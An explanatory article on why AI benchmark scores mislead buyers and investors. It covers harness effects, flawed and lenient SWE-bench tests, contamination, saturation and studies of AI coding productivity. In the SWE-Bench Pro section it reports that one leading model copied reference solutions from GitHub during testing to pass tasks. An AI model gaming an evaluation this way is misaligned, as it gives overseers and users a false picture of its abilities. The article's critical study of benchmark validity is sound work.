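# How AI benchmark scores can mislead investors and the public

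## What a benchmark score is and how it reaches the public

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, range from school arithmetic to fixing faulty software. Developers publish the results when they release a model, mostly as percentages. The headline score is the result a developer puts first in an announcement or advertisement.

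Many people who never see the test rely on benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new models. The European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

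### From tasks to a percentage

A benchmark needs tasks and a way to check whether a model has done them. For questions with one right answer, this is an answer key. For work such as programming, it is usually a set of automatic tests run on the model's output. A scoring rule, called the metric, then turns the results into a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school math word problems, to which the model gives short answers. The metric is exact match, so an answer counts only if it agrees with the key.

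A percentage score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes correctly. OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a desktop computer, has 369 tasks, so a score of 66.3% means that the model completed about 245 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of an existing program and a description of a fault reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model must change the code to repair the fault, and its score is the percentage of faults it repairs.

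A model needs other software, called a harness, to take a test. The harness gives the model each task, words the instructions, supplies the tools it may use and sets the number of attempts. It can change a score by several percentage points. For example, *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives two scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. A timeline of model releases lists 77.2%, while a later chart, for which every model ran under the same agent software, lists 71.4%. Other settings may also have differed, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Both scores can be correct, and a company can reasonably report how its model does in a setup that suits it, though a buyer with a different setup may have good reason to want the other figure.

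Even the wording of the instructions can change a model's score. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to Stanford HAI, variations in the prompt changed MMLU scores by around 4% to 5%. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer options per question, the estimated change is about 2%.

### Why a score is a proxy

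Nobody can measure "reasoning" or "coding ability" directly, so a benchmark measures something else as a proxy. How good the proxy is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had the same difficulty with traits such as personality.

A test's construct validity depends on the claim its score is used to support. Someone who answers 48 of 50 questions correctly on a written driving test knows the traffic rules, so the test has high construct validity as a measure of that knowledge. It has much less as a measure of driving, since no examiner has watched the candidate join a motorway in the rain.

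Professional exams raise the same problem when a language model takes them. After OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, many people concluded that it would soon replace lawyers. In The Markup's July 2024 article *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that a lawyer's job is not "to answer bar exam questions all day". The linguist Emily Bender made a broader criticism, telling The Markup that benchmarks "lack construct validity" because, in every case she knew of, the makers had not established that their test measured understanding. Both were talking mainly about question-and-answer tests. The objection is weaker for SWE-bench and OSWorld, which use tasks much closer to paid work, but it still applies because a programmer also has to find out what the customer wants, which is already written down in a benchmark task.

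To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some tasks that the researchers had constructed for the purpose. About half (53.4%) of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Publication at a leading conference therefore does not guarantee that a benchmark is valid. These figures cover research published up to 2024, not the much smaller group of tests that companies put in their announcements, which could be better or worse.

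### What benchmarks are good for

Researchers have good reason to keep using benchmarks, which are cheaper and quicker than most alternatives. Once someone has written the tasks and the answer key, a computer can run and score the test, and a developer can repeat it while training a model to see whether a change has helped. Judgement by human experts is slower and costs far more.

A benchmark also gives competitors a shared target. Eriksson and colleagues, whose review collects about 110 publications critical of benchmarks, nonetheless define a benchmark as a "shared framework for comparing AI models". Two laboratories can report results on the same questions without showing each other their software. Because the questions stay fixed, the results also record progress over years, provided that the test conditions stay comparable. The drawback, Narayanan told The Markup, is that a widely used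 benchmark is hard to abandon even if its quality is low, because people want to compare each new model with the previous ones.

By this record, progress has been very fast. The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026, includes the following rises.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Earlier best score | Later best score |
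|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | under 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) |
| OSWorld | Carry out tasks on a desktop computer | about 12% | 66.3% (early 2026) |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need browsing and file handling | about 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% (September 2025) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Do technical work through typed commands | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) |
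| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard original mathematics problems | near 0% (2024) | 31.3% (end of 2025) |

Models released since then are even stronger. A harness change that adds five or six points cannot explain a fifty-point rise, so there is no serious doubt that models are improving.

When rival models' scores are close, the harness and chance can easily decide which model comes first. On MMLU-Pro, the fifteen leading models all scored within little more than four points of one another, and on TaxEval, a test of tax questions, within about three. Stanford HAI also warns that tests their makers expected to last for years now reach saturation within months, meaning that the leading models score too near the maximum for the test to separate them.

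The Index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, write in Stanford HAI's report that "independent testing does not always confirm what developers report". The Index takes some scores from public leaderboards (rankings of models), but it also has to use companies' own figures from their papers, blog posts and product releases. It assumes that these figures are accurate, so the Index is not an independent check on them.

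Stanford HAI may overstate how unreliable some benchmarks are. It reports "invalid question rates" that range from 2% on a mathematics portion of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, but the axis of the accompanying chart is labelled "Precision@50". That term normally means the share of genuine faults among the 50 items that a detection method ranks as most suspect. If it means that here, 21 of the 50 most suspect GSM8K questions were bad, and the share of bad questions in the whole test could be far lower than 42%.

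### From the launch post to the buyer

A score usually first reaches the public in a developer's announcement. In December 2023 Google's chief executive said that a version of the company's Gemini model had "a score of 90.0%" on MMLU and was the first to outperform human experts on it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon said publicly that a new Llama model "is already around 82 MMLU". Both remarks, which The Markup quotes, leave out the test conditions. Someone who wants to know whether the two scores are comparable has to find out how each company worded its prompts and how many attempts it allowed. Where a company publishes that information, it is in a technical paper that few customers open.

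People who then summarise the results tend to leave out the type of task. Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, can compile code, train models and set up servers by typing commands. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a news article on Stanford HAI's own website, describes the result as a rise from 20% to 77.3% in the success rate of agents "handling real-world tasks". The phrase is defensible because the tasks are realistic, but a hospital manager or shop owner who reads it will think of other tasks, and the benchmark provides no evidence about those.

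Reports of a score also tend to omit the number of tasks, which matters to anyone comparing two products. One percentage point is fewer than four tasks on OSWorld but more than 120 questions on MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000. A one-point lead looks the same in print for either test, but it is much more likely to be due to chance on the smaller one.

One figure from the AI Index shows how a score can lose its qualification entirely. For one chart, the Index team divided the best model's score on each benchmark by a human baseline score. If people solve 80 tasks out of 100 and a model solves 76, the model's ordinary score is 76%, but its rescaled score is 95%. The top takeaways in Stanford HAI's report use this scale for SWE-bench Verified and make that clear, stating that performance rose from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline" in a year. On the ordinary scale, and with the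 same harness for every model, the best model in February 2026 solved 76.8% of the tasks.

The chapter behind the takeaway already uses the looser wording "close to 100%", though it explains the rescaling just beforehand. In the press, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) gave the jump as "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". Arahi AI, a company that sells AI agents, used the same numbers in promotional writing under the heading "From 60% to Nearly 100% in One Year", and added that this meant "reading bug reports, understanding codebases, and shipping fixes". *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post with buying advice for engineering teams, has "near 100%" in its text but "SWE-bench at 100%" in its title.

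A team leader who reads only that title will think that AI can now repair every fault in the test. In the common-harness results, the best model left nearly one in four unrepaired, a large difference for someone deciding how many programmers to keep for checking. But a few retellings of one figure can't show how often qualifying phrases get lost, and each writer may have worked directly from the Index instead of copying another. There is also no sign that anyone meant to mislead. People usually drop qualifying phrases when they shorten a text, and this one was already missing from the Index's own chapter.

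Investors read the same launch posts and summaries, sometimes with large sums at stake. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, major US technology stocks temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in market value. Stanford HAI connects the fall to the model's strong performance relative to costlier systems, so price mattered at least as much as any score.

Most of the context that is lost before a score reaches the public would fit into one sentence. "The model completed about 245 of 369 desktop-computer tasks, of which computer science students complete about 72%" includes the sample size, the type of task and the human comparison, and is hardly longer than a typical headline claim. A note on the harness would add another line.

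Critics draw two conclusions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that headline scores misrepresent how useful a model is, so buyers who rely on them will expect more than the model delivers at work, or something different. This would be wrong if models with higher scores were reliably and proportionately more useful. The second is that marketing depends on readers who cannot interpret the numbers. Bender suggested something close to this when she told The Markup that sellers "would like to have the public believe that the models are intelligent". This would be wrong if trained readers responded to the same advertisements in the same way, or if companies gained nothing from the misunderstanding. Either conclusion can be true without the other, because readers who know that a measure is poor can discount it, while others can misread even an excellent measure, for example by taking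 95% of a human baseline to mean 95% of the tasks.

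## How a score stops measuring the skill it is named after

A benchmark score can mislead even when people quote it correctly, because the test can stop measuring the skill it is named after. This can happen when the test questions or their answers were in a model's training data (contamination), when the test contains faulty tasks, or when the leading models score near the maximum (saturation). All three have happened to SWE-bench, the family of coding benchmarks behind many headline scores, and researchers have documented them in unusual detail.

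### How a GitHub issue becomes a graded task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problem reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python programs, whose code anyone can read on GitHub. For each issue, a programmer had already submitted a repair and tests to check it, together called a pull request. The model starts from the code as it stood before that repair and writes its own change, called a patch, without seeing the tests.

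OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a patch counts as a solution only if it passes every hidden test in two groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The tests are a weak point because the original programmers wrote them to check one particular repair, not to judge every possible one. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that the program ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires a warning in the exact words that the programmers chose in a later discussion. A model given only the user's report has almost no chance of producing the same wording.

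OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to look for such faults in 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some sound ones. From the rest, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team compiled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that soon became standard in launch announcements.

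OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the old one using the same agent software. Part of the rise may have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The faulty tests had therefore made the model look much weaker than it was.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

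The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which accepts only one way of writing the repair. One such task was to make Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show more information about data types in its diagrams. The original repair included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does.

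Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things the task description leaves out. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function. The model receives a description of only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so it can fix the bug described and still fail. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages refer to the 138 audited tasks, not the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. A model that solved all 418 other tasks and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, corresponds to about 404 tasks. That model may have failed only about 3% of the sound tasks, though someone reading its score would think it fails one repair in five.

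The calculation assumes that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. That is reasonable for one kind of fault, tests that reject correct patches, because o3 had consistently passed those tasks. For the same reason, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, had earlier put the share of faulty tasks at 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recalculate anyone's score with the flawed tasks removed. This matters more because OpenAI also competes on the benchmark.

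The benchmark had a ceiling near 84%, so it was close to saturation even though a fifth of the marks still seemed available. The best model was only 2.7 percentage points below that ceiling. For a score of about 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1.8 points, so a better model had hardly any room to score clearly higher than the best one.

### Why solving an impossible task is a bad sign

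A model can score above the 84% ceiling only by passing some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. A correct repair isn't enough to pass these tasks, because the model also has to produce a detail that the description does not contain. A model that passes them may therefore have seen the answers already, rather than being more capable.

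One of the 31 comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that is not in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps been "added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of Django. The model most likely learned of this later change from Django's published release notes.

Guesswork can explain some of these successes, because names in a well-kept program follow patterns. OpenAI accepts that a model might choose the name `get_annotation` unprompted. Guesswork is a less plausible explanation for all 31.

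This uncertainty makes it hard to judge the model's real ability. Suppose a model solves 404 tasks. If none of them is flawed, it has solved 97% of the benchmark's sound tasks. If 31 of them are flawed, it has solved 89%, but the headline score is the same in both cases.

OpenAI also tested directly for memorised answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models about each task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to draw out details, while a judge model recorded how much new information the other model's replies contained. For strong cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced original repairs or descriptions for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a task's description and repair from its identification number alone, and Claude reproduced a programmer's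 comment word for word.

OpenAI's evidence shows that the models had been exposed to tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for GPT-5.1 and three smaller, faster models. Human experts showed each model an issue piece by piece and looked for details in its replies that they had not yet shown it. Every model gave clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and could recall the contents of the repair or the tests on more than 18%.

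A model that remembers a task might have solved it without that memory. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what the code did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The changes might have made the tasks harder, so the team repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. The models took more steps on the disguised versions, but their success rate held steady, which suggests that the drop on SWE-bench Verified happened mainly because the tasks had become less familiar.

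A model that already knows Django will find a fault in it faster, which helps a company whose website runs on Django, so familiarity with a program is not always cheating. That familiarity doesn't help a company with private code, for which the model's lower score on unfamiliar code is the better guide.

### Wrong answers marked right

Hidden tests can also be too lenient. In another Django task, the program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tries only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches pass it without doing the conversion. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps across SWE-bench Verified by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and then write tests to catch them.

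The team used these stronger tests to recheck 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents, and rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the average drop was 14.56 points.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because the new tests can be too narrow, just as the old ones were. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 (10.6%) where their own tests depended on details of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before reporting results, and describe 10.6% as a conservative rate of wrong rejections. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a 2026 review, disputes this because 10.6% is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. An earlier study of three systems, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that on average 7.8% of passing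 patches were wrong. The 19.78% is thus probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

Narrow and wide tests lower a model's score, while lenient tests and memorised answers raise it. These errors affect different tasks and different models, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Usefulness is a separate question, because a program's maintainers might refuse a patch that passes even a good set of tests.

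### The replacement lasted five months

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks from 11 programs in several programming languages. Many of its repairs span several files. OpenAI had questioned models about both benchmarks and found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could recite a complete repair.

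The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how an automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

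If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, as the first review concluded, a model that solves only sound tasks can score at most 72.6%. On the engineers' count, it can score at most 65.9%. The best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which must include at least 56 that the first review considered broken, or 105 on the engineers' count. Lenient tests, which the two reviews found in about 30 and 69 tasks, account for some of these passes. A model can pass other broken tasks by inferring an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or because it knows the answer.

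A model can also look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub during the test on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

The repaired benchmark suggests that the rise in scores was real. Dan and colleagues, some of whom made the original SWE-Bench Pro, discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391. That total of 480 is far above OpenAI's estimate, partly because it includes 228 tasks whose repairs were to the grading software or the computer environment. The team also cut off internet access and graded every patch on a fresh copy of the program. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the company's own agent software, solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks.

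The repairs help to explain why the score is so high. In one task, a model must list the applications on a Mac. The correct answer in the hidden test is "Sample", but several models had reported "Sample.app" because the old instructions did not mention dropping the ending. Once the engineers added this, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had done before. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, no earlier system had solved 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. Memorization may still account for part of the 99.4%, since the original repairs were public before developers trained these models, and blocking the internet does not stop a model from recalling its training data.

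The benchmark is saturated at this level. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four tasks, and a perfect score would be only 0.6 points higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, and the two models' statistical margins overlap almost entirely. The test remains useful for cheaper systems, since the weakest in the comparison solved 87.2% of the tasks. A score of 99.4% also does not mean that the model can do 99.4% of a programmer's work, because that work can include many tasks harder than those in the test.

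### How common these weaknesses are

SWE-bench may look worse than other benchmarks because it has received more scrutiny than most, but a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues suggests that it is probably not an outlier. Nearly every article they reviewed had a weakness in at least one area. Of the articles that defined the ability being tested, 47.8% used a contested definition, so a high score on "reasoning" or "harmlessness" may not mean what readers think it means.

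Benchmark makers also often chose tasks for convenience. They used only easily obtained data in 12.3% of cases and some in another 27.0%. This can distort results in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. For example, competition mathematics problems often use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, because contestants may not use calculators, so success on them would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. 38.2% of benchmarks reused questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which are more likely to have been in a model's training data.

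These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was only moderate. The reviewers also assessed what the articles reported and did not rerun the tests, so they would not have noticed a fault like the missing function name in the Pylint task. SWE-bench had faults even though it would probably have done well in such a review, since it uses real repairs by working programmers and a strict scoring rule.

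### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but still defends them. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that models' scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that their rankings mostly do. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a benchmark with inflated scores can still identify the better model if it inflates every model's score by about the same amount.

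The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what a picture shows. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate*, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. Hardt adds that the ranking held even on a dataset of messy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

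He is less confident about language models, because each developer trains on different data and some models are better prepared for the test. "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test," he writes. He proposes giving every model the same practice material before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) apply this method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, after finding that existing benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways, even when they test similar skills. Buyers who compare launch announcements don't have scores adjusted this way.

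*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examines 47 public models on four older question-and-answer tests and finds that contamination raised scores but rarely changed the models' order. Differences in test format may affect rankings more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own rankings with those from HELM, an existing evaluation project. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 on ten benchmarks. On four others, where scoring depended on the exact form of a free-form answer, it was only 0.25, probably because the two projects worded their prompts differently.

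The SWE-bench results partly support Hardt. When Yu and colleagues applied their stronger tests, scores fell by 14.56 points on average, but the rank correlation was still 0.82. All 30 agents changed rank, but many agents can move without much change in the overall order. Under an earlier, milder correction, 24 of them moved although the correlation was 0.98. The comparison also covered only the 30 best agents, and including weak ones would probably have shown a steadier order.

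The top agent, however, lost 16.6 points and dropped to fifth, while the runner-up, which had been 1.4 points behind, lost 12.0 and took the lead. *UTBoost* (2025) similarly reports that the top two agents on the 2025 leaderboard, originally at 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6% after corrections to the tests and the grading software. So the order is fairly reliable where the gaps are wide but unreliable near the top, where companies compete to claim the best model.

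A ranking can also depend on how many easy tasks a benchmark contains. On the full repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (94.9% against 93.2%). Dan and colleagues selected 51 hard tasks from the same set, of which Sonnet solved 88.2% and Gemini 58.8%. The two models ran under different agent software, and 51 tasks is a small sample, but a gap of 15 tasks is too large to dismiss as chance. A company that needs help with difficult repairs would do better with Sonnet, even though it ranks lower on the full benchmark.

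Even a perfectly reliable ranking would leave many buyers without the information they need. A ranking is enough for someone who has already decided to buy one of two products, but a manager deciding how many patches people must check by hand needs to know how often the model is wrong. For the top agent on SWE-bench Verified, changing the tests raised the estimated error rate from 21% to 38%.

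## What benchmark gains predict about useful work

A benchmark tests a model by itself, but most buyers pay for the work that people produce with the model's help. A higher score matters to them only if that work improves too. Researchers have studied this in software, medicine and the laboratory, mostly by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. Such studies take months to run and publish, so nearly all concern models that developers have since replaced. They are better evidence of why scores and usefulness differ than of how useful today's models are.

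### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches that had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests, to find out whether such patches are good enough to use. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes go into an open-source program, and these four worked on three of the 12 programs in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

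The maintainers also judged 47 of the original human repairs and would have accepted only 68% of them, though all had been added to the programs years before. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

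Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported fault, or broke something else. Others fixed it, but their code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Hidden tests cannot catch poorly written code that works, because they only check how the program behaves. A company that expects to maintain its software for ten years has good reason to care about how the code is written.

The models could probably have done better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which is weak evidence that the gap was widening. When METR counted only models that had led the field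 at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

### Whether programmers work faster

A model can write imperfect patches and still save a programmer time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether AI does save time, run for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in programs they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

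The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), although they believed that it had made them faster. The best models of the time could already repair between 40% and 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who had used those scores to forecast time saved would have wrongly predicted a speedup for this group.

Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions.

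Checking a model's work can take up the time it saves. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and that instructing the model and checking its work takes 25 minutes. If the work is unusable, the programmer still has to spend the full hour. The average time is then 25 minutes plus 60 minutes multiplied by the failure rate, so AI saves time only if it succeeds on more than about 42% of tasks. At a 40% success rate, it adds a minute per task, while at 80% it saves 23 minutes. If instructing and checking took only ten minutes, it would save 38 minutes at the same 80% success rate.

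The developers also knew things nobody had written down, such as which older features a change must not disturb. The model lacked this context, and AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best. SWE-bench uses written task descriptions, so it cannot measure how much this unwritten knowledge matters. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new or unfamiliar programs, where developers have less of it.

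In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who brought more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

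The true time saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much developers had sped up since early 2025.

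Other trials found gains with much older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

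The assistant was far less capable than the models in METR's first trial, yet the result was better. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because a developer can complete more tasks by splitting the work into smaller pieces, while METR's developers fixed their tasks in advance. But the difference also suggests that the kind of work and the people doing it can matter more than the model's score.

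### From more code to finished software

When AI speeds up the writing of code, somebody still has to review and deploy it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

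AI was probably not responsible for the whole increase. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. They link AI to a rise of about 1.5 times. The rest occurred among all developers at once in early 2026 and could have had other causes. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. However, both methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

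There is little sign that the developers inflated their pull request counts. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. But reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. He and colleagues had no data on outages or long-term maintenance, so any harm from this change may not have appeared yet.

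The gain also depended on the age of the code. In repositories (the folders that hold a project's code) created since 2022, AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. METR's first trial used only large, mature programs, so its slowdown is more consistent with this finding than the two headline figures would suggest. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

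In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, until a project published a new version. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similarly active developers from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that carry out assigned tasks alone.

| Weekly output per developer | Average increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
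|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases to users | 30% |

The seller of a coding tool could truthfully quote any of these rows. The first is the least informative, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. Each row is an average of individual developers' percentage changes, and the least active developers had the largest changes. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

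Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to bottlenecks. A person still has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release, and the tools speed up these steps much less. As a simplified example, suppose writing code is 30% of the work on a release. A model that does it instantly leaves the other 70%, so the same team can produce at most 43% more releases (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). A model with a higher coding score could not raise that limit unless it also helped with other steps, such as review.

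Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them. The study covers only public projects on GitHub, so it provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

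Reports from AI companies need the same care. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that this corresponds to more than a doubling of researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People judge their own productivity badly, but bottlenecks would make value rise less than speed.

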